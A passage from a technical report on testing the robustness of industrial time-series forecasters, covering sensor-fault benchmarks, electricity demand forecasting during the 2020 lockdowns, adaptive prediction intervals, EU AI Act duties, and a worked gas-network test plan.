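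However, the shorter forecast had a large effect on the ratios. For six-hour forecasts of all channels, DLinear's error rose from 0.261 to 0.333, a degradation ratio of 1.27. For six-hour forecasts of the oil temperature, it rose from 0.018 to 0.112, a ratio of 6.19. The second ratio is so large mainly because the clean error is so small. The errors are not directly comparable because they refer to different targets.

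The gas forecaster predicts one pressure 30 minutes ahead, so its task is closer to the short oil-temperature forecast than to the standard ETTh1 test. A supplier that advertised it with degradation ratios from a test on all channels might understate the ratio and name the wrong fault as the worst.

### The same architecture can change when retrained

Training starts from random numbers and the search for good settings also involves chance, so Windmann and colleagues ran both three times. The leading architectures on each dataset stayed the same, and most degradation ratios changed little. PatchTST on the Beijing data was an exception, with degradation ratios of 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347 in the three runs. Its error on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

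The researchers also examined 14 versions of PatchTST from the bad run that had performed almost equally well on clean validation data. Four of them, which combined a larger network with a high learning rate, were very sensitive to spikes and had an average degradation of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33. The result of a fault test therefore applies to one trained model rather than to its architecture. If the gas company retrains its forecaster each spring, it should repeat the test each time, even if the accuracy has not changed.

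A gas company could also use faults when choosing between versions of its forecasting model. In the benchmark, the researchers select models on clean data only, because they assume that the user does not know which faults will occur. A company with maintenance records can identify typical faults, add them to its validation data and discard the versions that are sensitive to them, as long as it keeps separate data for the final test.

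### Methods for making forecasters more robust

Windmann and colleagues tested seven methods to improve robustness on the five architectures they trained themselves. The table shows each method's average effect on worst-scenario degradation in the main run. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | How it works | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on small input changes chosen to cause the largest error | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
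| Randomised training | Trains on inputs with random noise | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | Trains on simulated sensor faults | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | Combines the forecasts of several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | Feeds noisy copies of the input to a finished model and combines the forecasts | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
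| Adaptive robust loss | Reduces the influence of extreme errors during training | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | Rescales each window by its own average and spread, then reverses this in the forecast | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

No method helps on every dataset. Adversarial and randomised training work best on the Beijing and wind turbine data, where noise and other value faults do the most damage, plausibly because both methods train the model on slightly wrong values. On Traffic, where missing data and stuck sensors are the main problem, both methods make the degradation slightly worse.

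Fault augmentation seems to help on all four datasets, but not reliably. In repeated training runs, it increased degradation on the wind turbine data in one run and on the Beijing data in another. Traffic was the only dataset with a clear gain in all three runs, and the gains on ETTh1 were close to zero. The training faults differ from the test faults, so a model cannot do well just by memorising the test faults. A gas company would follow the same principle by training on slow drifts and testing on constant offsets.

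Ensembles lowered the average clean error on every dataset in all three runs. They are a low-risk way to improve accuracy, but their effect on degradation varied.

RevIN reduced the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic but made the forecasts less robust, raising both the degradation and the fault-time error. If the sensor at the critical point in the gas network drifts upwards by 0.1 bar, the average of the window also becomes 0.1 bar too high. RevIN subtracts this average, which removes the drift from the neural network's input. It then adds the average back, so the forecast is exactly 0.1 bar too high. Windmann and colleagues consider distorted window statistics a possible explanation for their results, but they have not isolated the cause.

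### Faults that occur together

Both benchmarks inject one type of fault at a time, but a power failure or a storm can cause several types at once. Two other studies from 2026 examine combinations of faults, also using simulated ones.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on six datasets with four kinds of structured fault. The first shifts a spike in time, and the second breaks the usual relationship between sensors. The third makes the recent readings follow a new pattern while blocks of data go missing around the change. In the fourth, a sensor fault spreads to other sensors' readings and causes further gaps. The software places each fault where it is likely to affect the forecast most.

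The spike and the broken relationship raised most models' error by less than 20 percent, but the other two faults often multiplied it many times. The error of TimesFM, a foundation model with the second-lowest error on clean data, rose from 0.516 to an average of 162.7. The error of LSTM, a recurrent network that ranked 14th on clean data, rose from 0.733 to 0.780. Recurrent networks therefore did well, as they had in the 2025 benchmark.

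These figures may mislead because a few extreme cases dominate the averages, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Even a forecast that repeats the last reading went from 1.2 to 129.5, so some of the injected changes must have been enormous. Zhao and colleagues also compare every forecast with the original, undisturbed future readings, so a model that continues a new pattern in the recent readings counts as wrong, although it would be right if the process had really changed.

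Their results also show how ratios can mislead. The faults raised the errors of two models, N-BEATS and FEDformer, by similar amounts, 21.1 and 23.2. But the average degradation ratio was 55 for N-BEATS and 23 for FEDformer, mainly because N-BEATS had less than half of FEDformer's error on clean data. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the absolute increase next to the ratio. The faults can be combined further, and the order matters, since applying a drift before a spike gives different data from applying it after. Zhao and colleagues leave systematic tests of such combinations to future work.

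*Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) studies the simultaneous loss of many road sensors. A model that combines information from all sensors is usually more accurate than one that forecasts each sensor from its own history. But when a sensor stops reporting, the system typically fills in that sensor's average value, and this false reading affects the forecasts for working sensors too. On one highway network, the combined model's error was 42.9 percent lower than that of separate forecasts, but 7.4 percent higher when half of the sensors had stopped reporting.

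The model first condenses each sensor's history into a short list of numbers. As a remedy, the researchers hide some sensors during training and teach the model to predict the missing lists from the remaining ones. When sensors fail in operation, the model uses these predictions instead of the false averages. With this change, the advantage on the same network was still 42.0 percent after half of the sensors had failed, and accuracy with all sensors working was no worse.

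The method requires information about which sensors have failed. This is easy to get when a sensor stops transmitting, but a sensor stuck at 4.1 bar keeps sending plausible values, so the gas company would need a separate fault detector to flag it. Shabanpour and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on how much information the sensors' readings contain about one another, which an operator can check beforehand by comparing combined and separate forecasts on complete data.

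### What the results can and cannot support

A poor result in a fault-injection test is strong evidence of a weakness. If the gas forecaster's error triples when one sensor sticks, the company knows about a problem that it must fix or guard against. A good result is weaker evidence of robustness, because it covers only the faults, fault strengths and time windows tested, whereas a formal proof would also cover the cases in between. Neither benchmark includes real changes in the industrial process.

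Faults of equal severity can differ in the physical harm they cause. A drift of 0.75 standard deviations is about 0.11 bar in a steady gas network, but 0.3 bar in one whose pressure has a standard deviation of 0.4 bar. Both count as severity 1, though the second could hide a dangerous rise in pressure. The direction of the fault also matters, because a sensor that reads too low can conceal excess pressure. SensorFault-Bench uses only upward drifts and spikes by default. The same architectures led when these were reversed, but MSE ignores the direction of an error.

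The mix of fault severities also affects the result. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, Chronos-2's degradation on Traffic fell from 1.911 to 1.382 for the same model and fault types. A degradation ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of severities. The researchers state that their scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits", and they recommend the benchmark for screening models before a plant-specific test. The benchmark does not set an acceptable level of degradation.

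The code is public, so a company can adapt the test to its own plant by changing the strength of each fault, the number of affected sensors and the weight of each severity. If the gas company finds from its records that pressure sensors drift by up to 0.2 bar between inspections, it can use that as the upper limit. Its results will no longer be comparable with the published ones, but they will describe its own network better. The test takes little computing time. Training the models for ETTh1 took about 43 hours on a graphics processor, while testing the selected ones took about 20 minutes.

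Windmann and colleagues also call for checks against recorded faults, including field studies that compare how models rank under simulated and real faults. These checks are harder because there is no fault-free copy of the data from the same period. If a gas sensor stuck for six hours last January, the company can still measure the forecast error, provided another sensor recorded the true pressure at the critical point. To calculate a degradation ratio, it also has to reconstruct what the stuck sensor should have shown, for example from a second gauge on the same pipe.

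## Electricity demand forecasting in the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, and demand fell on most of Europe's electricity grids within weeks. The meters still worked, but the forecasting models had been trained on data from years in which factories, offices and schools opened on weekdays. Tests that inject sensor faults do not show how a model performs when the sensors are accurate but demand patterns have changed.

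### How far demand and forecasting errors moved

French electricity consumption fell by 15 to 20 percent during the lockdown, compared with about 5 percent in the 2008–2009 economic crisis, according to *System Operations impact of Covid-19* (Carlini, Boulet and colleagues, 2020). In Spain, the fall reached 17 to 19 percent while all non-essential work was stopped. The daily pattern also changed in France, where the afternoon dip became as deep as the one at night.

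Mild weather explains part of the fall. Enedis, which runs most of France's local networks, recorded 17.6 percent less consumption in April 2020 than in April 2019, but April 2020 was much warmer. Over all of 2020, weather-corrected demand fell by only 3.5 percent, according to the national grid operator RTE's annual review, *Bilan électrique français 2020* (2021). A model's average error for the year could therefore look acceptable even if its errors in spring were very large.

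Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), three researchers at the electricity company EDF, studied the lockdown's effect on forecasts in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They used a generalised additive model (GAM), EDF's main forecasting tool, which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs, including demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019 and tested several ways of adapting it. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the error as a percentage of true demand.

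| Method | 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with a Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, reset when the lockdown began | Same as above | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data only | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
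| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month, the standard model's root mean square error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts, so its mean squared error rose by a factor of about 7.4. By late spring, the combination had nearly returned to its earlier accuracy. All these errors are somewhat lower than they would be in real operation, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

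### How an adaptive model recovers

A Kalman filter corrects a model's parameters whenever a new measurement arrives. Obst and colleagues left the GAM's curves unchanged and used the filter to adjust only the factors that multiply them. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so each model receives one new value a day.

A simplified version with a single adjustable demand level, in gigawatts (GW), works as follows:

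1. The model forecasts the next value from its current level.
2. When the true demand arrives, the filter calculates the error, true demand minus forecast.
3. It adds a share of the error, called the gain, to the level.
4. It updates its uncertainty about the level. Each measurement reduces this uncertainty, and a fixed allowance for daily change increases it again.

The gain is p / (p + s), where p is the variance of the filter's level estimate and s is the variance of the ordinary random variation in demand. When p is small, a new error changes the level estimate little.

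Suppose the model forecasts 60 GW, but demand drops to 51 GW and stays there. With s = 1 and p = 0.11, the gain is 0.1, and the filter corrects a tenth of the remaining error each day. An engineer who knows that a lockdown has begun can reset p to 9, which raises the gain to 0.9 for the first correction. The gain then falls as the filter's uncertainty, p, shrinks.

| Day | Error without a reset (GW) | Error with a reset (GW) |
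|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

The reset does not improve the first day's forecast, because the filter adapts only after a forecast error. Obst and colleagues partly solved this with data from Italy, where the national lockdown had begun a week earlier. They measured how the lockdown had changed the parameters of an Italian model and transferred the change to the French one. On the first two days, this cut the root mean square error to 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. Later, the transfer made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

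### The 2021 forecasting competition

Farrokhabadi and colleagues organised a competition on demand forecasting after the first lockdowns. For 30 days from 18 January 2021, entrants predicted the next day's hourly demand in an undisclosed area that used 1.1 GW on average. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which combined many adaptive models and weighted them by recent performance. The third-placed entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), also used a combination that changed as new data arrived.

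The table gives the winners' mean absolute errors in megawatts. Every model, including those in the first row, also has a simple correction based on its most recent errors.

| Further adaptation | Linear model | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter, reset in March 2020, no allowance for later change | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Kalman filter, large constant allowance for change | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
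| VIKING, which estimates the allowance from the data | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

One kind of adaptation halved the linear model's error, but another doubled the neural network's. The setting that doubled the error had been among the best in the French study, with an error of 1.59 percent in late spring. That test began as soon as the filter was reset, whereas the competition took place ten months later, when a filter that allows for no further change reacts slowly. A provider therefore has to test an adaptation method over a long period as well as during the first shock.

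Human intervention did not help the winners either. They kept changing their method during the competition and finished with an error of 10.84 megawatts. Their initial method would have given an error of 10.51 megawatts.

The results also show why the degradation ratio is hard to apply to a distribution shift. The neural network without further adaptation had an error of 20.6 megawatts in early 2020, before the pandemic, and 16.7 megawatts in the competition. The competition month was probably easier to forecast, since adaptation could reduce the error to about 12 megawatts, so the lower error doesn't show that the upheaval improved the model. After a real change, there is no undisturbed version of the same hours to compare against, so it is better to compare the model with others over the same period.

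### Newer models under distribution shift

Researchers still use the competition data. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) tests new methods on it and on a second period of unstable demand, the energy crisis.

Foundation models seem attractive for such periods because of their broad training. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) argues for using them in energy forecasting because much of the data comes from critical infrastructure and is confidential, so developers often have little to train on. But their accuracy depends on what other data the user can supply. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared four foundation models with four models trained from scratch on three sets of electricity demand data. Chronos-2 was the most accurate when it received good forecasts of covariates, which are related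 quantities such as temperature. It became less accurate as those forecasts became noisier, and TimesNet, one of the models trained from scratch, was more accurate under severe uncertainty.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) compared forecast accuracy in ordinary periods and during price spikes. Deep learning models lost proportionally less accuracy during spikes, but they were also less accurate in ordinary periods. Chronos-2 with covariates was one of the two best individual methods, and combining it with the other gave the best results in both conditions. However, the study defines spikes as the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices. Every dataset contains such values, so the study tests performance in rare conditions rather than under a lasting change like a lockdown.

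Past crises such as the 2020 lockdowns are also a doubtful test of how foundation models handle unforeseen events, because a model's public training data may already include the demand curves from 2020.

### Prediction intervals as a warning

A prediction interval helps an operator judge how much to rely on a single forecast. For a forecast of 60 GW, the interval might be 58.5 to 61.5 GW, and it should contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If 90 percent intervals contain the true value only half the time, the model is less reliable than the intervals suggest.

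Conformal inference builds prediction intervals from a model's past errors. If 90 percent of those errors were no larger than 1.5 GW, the 90 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.5 GW. The method works with any forecasting model. However, its coverage guarantee assumes that past and future data are exchangeable (roughly, that their order does not matter), and a lockdown violates this assumption.

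The operator can use the violation as an alarm. If the 90 percent intervals are correct and the errors are independent, the probability of five or more misses in ten daily forecasts is about 0.2 percent, so five misses in the first week of a lockdown would be strong evidence that something had changed. Misses in neighbouring half-hours would be weaker evidence, because their errors tend to occur together. The operator would still need to find the cause, since a faulty meter can produce the same misses.

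### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that widens the intervals after misses and narrows them after hits:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target share of misses, 0.1 for 90 percent coverage, and αₜ is the share the method currently uses. errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore offset one miss.

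| Sequence, starting from αₜ = 0.1 | New αₜ | Half-width of the next interval |
|---|---|---|
| One hit | 0.1005 | 89.95th percentile of past errors |
| One miss | 0.0955 | 90.45th percentile |
| Ten misses in a row | 0.0550 | 94.5th percentile |
| 23 misses in a row | −0.0035 | Infinite |

An infinite interval always contains the true value but is useless for scheduling power stations. With one forecast a day, this sequence also takes more than three weeks. In practice the intervals may widen sooner, because the method takes its percentiles from a record of past errors that grows to include the new, larger ones. A higher γ makes the method react faster but also makes the intervals fluctuate more in calm periods.

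Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. With their settings, the share differs from the target by at most 0.905 / (0.005 × T), or 181/T, after T forecasts. This limit is about 2 percentage points after a year of hourly forecasts, but almost 50 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts, which is too loose to be useful.

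They tested the method on share prices, among other data. Fixed intervals failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals covered it close to 90 percent of the time. They present in detail four shares for which fixed intervals clearly failed, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 they examined.

Intervals with correct average coverage can still be dangerous to rely on, because all the misses could fall on very cold evenings, when demand is highest. A method could also reach 90 percent coverage by giving infinite intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones the tenth time. A provider should therefore report the width of the intervals along with their coverage, and report both separately for critical conditions. Adaptation also makes coverage less useful as a warning, because it brings coverage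 back towards 90 percent while the forecasts may still be poor. Operators can keep a second, fixed set of intervals for monitoring, or treat a sharp fall in αₜ as the warning.

### Feedback loops

Unlike adapting the intervals, a Kalman filter changes the forecasts themselves. If a high-risk system keeps learning in this way after sale, its outputs may affect the data it receives later and so distort what it learns, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Under Article 15(4), as reproduced on the European Commission's help desk, the provider must prevent such distortion or keep the risk as low as possible.

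An adaptive gas-pressure forecaster could learn to predict too low because the control system acts on its correct forecasts. For example, it might correctly predict 5.3 bar, after which the control system lowers the pressure and the sensor reads 4.2 bar. The model would treat the difference of 1.1 bar as a forecast error. With a gain of 0.1, it would predict 5.19 bar the next time the same conditions arose. After four successful interventions, the forecast would be 4.92 bar, below the limit of 5 bar, and the control system would not prevent the fifth rise.

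The gas company can prevent this by excluding periods with an intervention from the updates, or by giving the model the valve commands as an input so it can learn their effect. Excluding the periods is simpler, but it removes most of the already rare examples of high pressure.

### When adaptation becomes a new system

An adaptive model soon differs from the one the provider tested. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital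 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes during the initial assessment. The July 2026 amendment did not change this exception, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

A sentence such as "the model adapts to new data" would hardly determine the changes in advance. The provider could specify which parameters may change, by how much and how quickly, which data the model must ignore, and when it reverts to an earlier version. The provider would then test the system at the limits of the permitted changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank with corporate members, concludes that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It treats routine retraining on new data of the same kind as a borderline case, and the Commission has promised guidelines. If the gas company retrains its forecaster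 each spring, it would be prudent to describe the procedure in the first assessment.

The lockdown shows how hard it is to choose the limits. If the provider of a high-risk load forecaster had allowed its model to shift its demand forecast by at most 10 percent, the model would have reached that limit in March 2020, just when it most needed to adapt. A limit of 25 percent would have been enough for France, but the provider would have had to show that the system remained safe across the whole range. The recital describes systems that adapt automatically, so it may not cover a manual reset of the filter. The provider could still avoid a new assessment if it had planned the reset from the start.

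In an emergency, Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to approve a justified request to put a high-risk system into service for a limited period while its conformity assessment is under way, for example to protect key infrastructure. However, the decision takes time, and the largest forecasting errors may come in the first days.

Fast adaptation also makes faulty data more dangerous. In the 60 GW example, a meter that reads 9 GW too low would shift the next forecast by 0.9 GW at the normal gain and by 8.1 GW after a reset. A real fall in demand and a failed meter can produce the same error, so the filter cannot separate them using the error alone. A provider can require confirmation from a second source, such as readings from neighbouring substations, before a large update, but this slows the reaction to real changes. The fault tests should cover the adaptive system over several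 weeks, including the time after the meter recovers, because the model may keep the wrong parameters.

### Whether a provider can test for the unforeseen

An engineer can describe a sudden one-fifth fall in demand without knowing its cause, even though nobody could reasonably have required a grid operator in 2019 to test its model against a pandemic lockdown. Three kinds of requirement could prepare a system for such a fall.

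A regulator or a standard could require tests on unusual periods that the developer kept out of the training data, such as a lockdown, an energy crisis or an extreme winter. These tests use real data and cost little. The main objection is that one crisis is a poor guide to the next. For example, during France's second lockdown, in November 2020, weather-corrected demand was only 2.5 percent lower than a year earlier (RTE, 2021). Developers may also tune their models to the periods they expect to be tested on.

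*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) used weekend data from before the stay-at-home orders to simulate demand under them, which improved the forecasts. The French results only partly support this approach. The model that treated every day as a Saturday was worse than the standard model during the first month, but adding it to the combination reduced the error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because its forecasts were too low when the others were too high.

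Another requirement could be to detect inputs outside the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. A demand level above anything in the training data is easy to detect. The lockdown was harder to detect because the date, the temperature and the previous day's demand could all look normal on its first morning. The relationship between these inputs and the demand that followed had changed, but this showed only in the forecast errors, so an automatic detector would have missed the first day. The control room did not need a detector because the government had announced the closures. A provider can include such events in the stated domain and make a person responsible for reporting them.

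The provider could also have to supply a fallback for when the forecasts become unreliable. A gas network can switch to a cautious pressure setting, but an electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so its operators always need some forecast. The fallback may be no better than the model it replaces. In the French study, the error of a simple model that used only past demand rose from 4.10 to 5.44 percent, a far smaller relative increase than the GAM's, but the simple model was still less accurate than the unadapted GAM in all three periods. In the competition, a similar model was more accurate than the unadapted GAM, with an error of 14.6 megawatts compared with 22.7. A provider that relies on a fallback has to test it on the same unusual periods as the main model, and may find it better to keep the main model running with larger power reserves.

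## From legal duty to test plan: the Industrial AI Robustness Card and a worked example

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk forecasting model to test it against limits set beforehand, and public benchmarks supply faults to inject. The provider still has to decide which tests its system needs, which results are good enough and how to record them. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) proposed a template for part of this work in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*. The group includes researchers from Helmut Schmidt University, Siemens and the Fraunhofer institute IOSB.

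### What the card contains

The card is a short document about one AI model for industrial time series. Windmann and colleagues link the card's five parts to provisions of the AI Act.

| Part of the card | Contents | Provisions named |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model, dataset, version, date, provider and place of use | Articles 11 and 13(3), Annex IV |
| Intended use | What the model is for and what it is not for | Article 13 |
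| Data | Origin, cleaning, quality and operational design domain | Articles 10(2) to (4) and 11, Annex IV point 2(a) |
| Evaluation | Several performance metrics, uncertainty and stress tests | Articles 9(6) to (8), 13(3)(b) and 15(1) to (4) |
| Limitations | Conditions in which the model may fail, gaps in the data and reliance on simulated cases | Article 13(b), Annex IX |

Two of these references need correcting. Point 2(d) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* covers the description of datasets, and point 3 covers the limits of a system's performance. Annex IX covers the registration of tests in real-world conditions.

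A more serious gap is that the card only recommends setting acceptance thresholds in advance, which Article 9(8) requires. The card also gives no method for deriving them. A company could therefore fill in every field and still not know whether its model had passed.

### How the protocol works

The card comes with a protocol for producing the evidence:

1. Check the data. Calculate the share of missing readings for each sensor, compare different periods to find drift, and record the software and dataset versions so that others can repeat the test.
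2. Split the record chronologically into training, validation and test data, with a gap between them.
3. Define the operational design domain.
4. Build a scenario catalogue, which is a list of stress tests. Use real batches, machines or operating periods where possible, and simulated faults where real ones are too rare.
5. Measure uncertainty. For a forecasting model, this means the coverage and width of its prediction intervals, both on normal test data and in every scenario.
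6. Run the stress tests, vary the severity of simulated faults and compare all metrics with those on normal test data. For the weakest scenarios, decide whether to fix the problem, monitor it or accept the risk.

The chronological split matters because neighbouring windows are almost identical. If the gas company assigned its windows at random, the model might train on the window that ends at 10:00 and be tested on the one that ends at 10:01, which shares 89 of its 90 rows. A 120-minute gap between the last training window and the first test window prevents any overlap, because it is long enough for 90 minutes of input and 30 minutes of forecast.

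For the operational design domain, Windmann and colleagues suggest an acceptable range for each sensor, or a curve that shows how often each value occurs in the training data. Ranges for individual sensors would not detect the new power station in the gas network, because high demand is normal in the evening and only its occurrence at 3 a.m. is new. The gas company needs a demand range for each hour of the day.

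The protocol also measures how far each scenario differs from the training data. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must shift to turn one set of data into the other. For example, a constant drift of 0.1 bar gives a distance of 0.1 bar. This ranks scenarios by how unusual they are, not how dangerous, since a sensor stuck at 4.1 bar can hide a rise in pressure while producing ordinary readings.

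### The penicillin soft sensor

Windmann and colleagues filled in a card for a soft sensor that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. The data come from IndPenSim, a simulation of industrial-scale fermentation. The model is an LSTM that predicts 30 time steps from the previous 90. The stress tests add noise, remove channels and inject sensor faults. Interactive plots compare each scenario with the training data and each version of the model with earlier ones. Most of the effort went into organising the data and scenarios. Software could then generate the card automatically.

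The case shows that the template is practical but provides no evidence from a real plant. The researchers validated the soft sensor only offline. Their scenario catalogue leaves out long periods of fouling (build-up of deposits), rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the nutrient supply. The completed card therefore rules out production use and direct control of equipment.

Windmann and colleagues also state that the card is not enough for a high-risk system. It documents only the model, so it omits the hardware, the user documentation and the risk management that the AI Act requires. It covers security, explainability and interaction with operators only indirectly or not at all. For the gas company, a card would describe the neural network but not the filter in front of it, the pressure regulator or the monitor that takes over at 4.8 bar. A failure in any of these could contribute to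 a leak, so the company needs a test plan for the complete system.

### From a possible leak to a tolerable error

All figures for the gas network are illustrative, and a real operator would have to replace them with its own.

The company wants to prevent leaks, which become possible at 5.3 bar. If the pressure is heading for 5.3 bar and the forecast is 0.2 bar too low, the control system still acts, because the forecast of 5.1 bar is above its limit of 5 bar. If the forecast is 0.4 bar too low, it is 4.9 bar and the system does not act. The largest tolerable error is therefore 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3 bar.

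This limit applies only to forecasts that are too low. Forecasts that are too high need a separate limit, because a model that always forecast 5.1 bar would otherwise pass every test for missed rises.

The company has already decided to accept one missed rise in 50 years, which is 1 percent of rises if there are two a year. It cautiously assumes that every rise above 5 bar would reach 5.3 bar without intervention. To justify the 50-year figure, it has to consider what a leak could do and how often other parts of the network cause leaks.

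TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, follows a similar order when it certifies AI systems. According to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), the assessment starts with a statistical definition of the conditions of use, derives minimum performance from the risk, and then tests the finished model on independent random samples.

### From the tolerable error to the permitted fault-time error

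The gas forecaster's typical error under normal conditions is 0.122 bar. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, about 0.7 percent of forecasts are more than 0.3 bar too low, because 0.3 bar is 2.45 times the typical error.

Suppose that one rise in 20 coincides with a sensor fault or an unfamiliar demand pattern. Misses among the undisturbed rises then account for 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.7 percentage points, of the permitted 1 percent. That leaves 0.3 points for the disturbed rises, so the forecaster may miss 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 percent of them. The company rounds this down to 5 percent.

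In a normal distribution, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 typical errors below the average. The typical error during a fault can therefore be at most 0.3 / 1.645 = 0.182 bar, so the permitted squared error during a fault is 0.182² = 0.033 bar squared.

With one sensor stuck, the forecaster's error was 0.045 bar squared. That is a degradation ratio of 3, which is too high for this network, so the system fails. If a filter that detects flat lines reduces the ratio to 1.2, the error falls to 0.018 bar squared and the system passes.

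This calculation is conservative because it counts a rise as missed after one bad forecast, although the system makes a new forecast every minute. However, it assumes that the errors are centred on zero, and a stuck sensor can make most forecasts too low. If the forecasts are 0.15 bar too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 bar, the MSE is 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325. This is just within the limit, but about 7 percent of the forecasts are more than 0.3 bar too low. The company must therefore count missed rises as well as calculate the MSE. It must calculate the MSE from windows that precede a rise, because the small errors on calm days would lower the average.

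The permitted error is 2.2 times the clean error, but a limit of 2.2 on the degradation ratio would not be a safe substitute:

| Forecaster | Clean error | Degradation ratio | Fault-time error | Limit of 0.033 on the error | Limit of 2.2 on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 6 | 0.030 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 0.030 | 1.5 | 0.045 | Fail | Pass |

The ratio is still useful for noticing that a retrained model has become more sensitive to faults.

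### The test plan

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that a specific system will continue to behave acceptably, by stated criteria, under stated conditions. The gas company can turn each legal duty into such a claim. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Duty | Testable claim | Scenario | Metric | Pass mark | Document |
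|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance, Article 15(1) | The system misses at most 1 percent of dangerous rises | 473 independent rises, one in 20 with a disturbance | Missed rises | At most 1 | Test report and instructions for use |
| Appropriate accuracy, Article 15(1) | It makes less than one unnecessary pressure cut a year | Three years of records kept out of training | Unnecessary cuts | None | Test report and instructions for use |
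| Resilience to faults, Article 15(4) | It tolerates one stuck sensor | Each sensor in turn freezes before a rise and stays frozen; 93 rises per sensor | Fault-time error and missed rises | 0.033 bar squared and at most 1 miss per sensor | Test report and instructions for use |
| Resilience to faults, Article 15(4) | It tolerates drift between inspections | Each sensor in turn reads 0.2 bar too high or too low; 93 rises per sensor and direction | Fault-time error and missed rises | As for a stuck sensor | Test report and maintenance instructions |
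| Resilience to faults, Article 15(4) | It does not operate for long without data | All readings stop, at different pressures and times | Minutes until the cautious pressure setting | At most 15, or at once if the last reading was above 4.3 bar | Test report and instructions for use |
| Foreseeable risks, Article 9(2) | It recognises an unseen demand pattern | A new power station starts or stops at night; 59 simulated cases | Minutes until the cautious pressure setting | At most 15 in every case | Risk management file and monitoring plan |
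| Information for users, Article 13(3) | Its 90 percent prediction intervals are reliable | One forecast from each of 200 separate days | Coverage and half-width of the intervals | At least 172 of 200, and at most 0.3 bar | Instructions for use and monitoring plan |
| Fail-safe plan, Article 15(4) | The monitor brings the network to a safe state | All eight sensor combinations, a power failure and 299 timed runs on a test bench | Correct responses and minutes to stop a rise | All correct, and at most 5 minutes | Test report and risk management file |

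The pass marks for stuck and drifting sensors come from the 0.3 bar tolerance. If the system misses at most one of 93 rises, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 5 percent of all rises. The 0.2 bar drift is the largest that maintenance crews have found between inspections.

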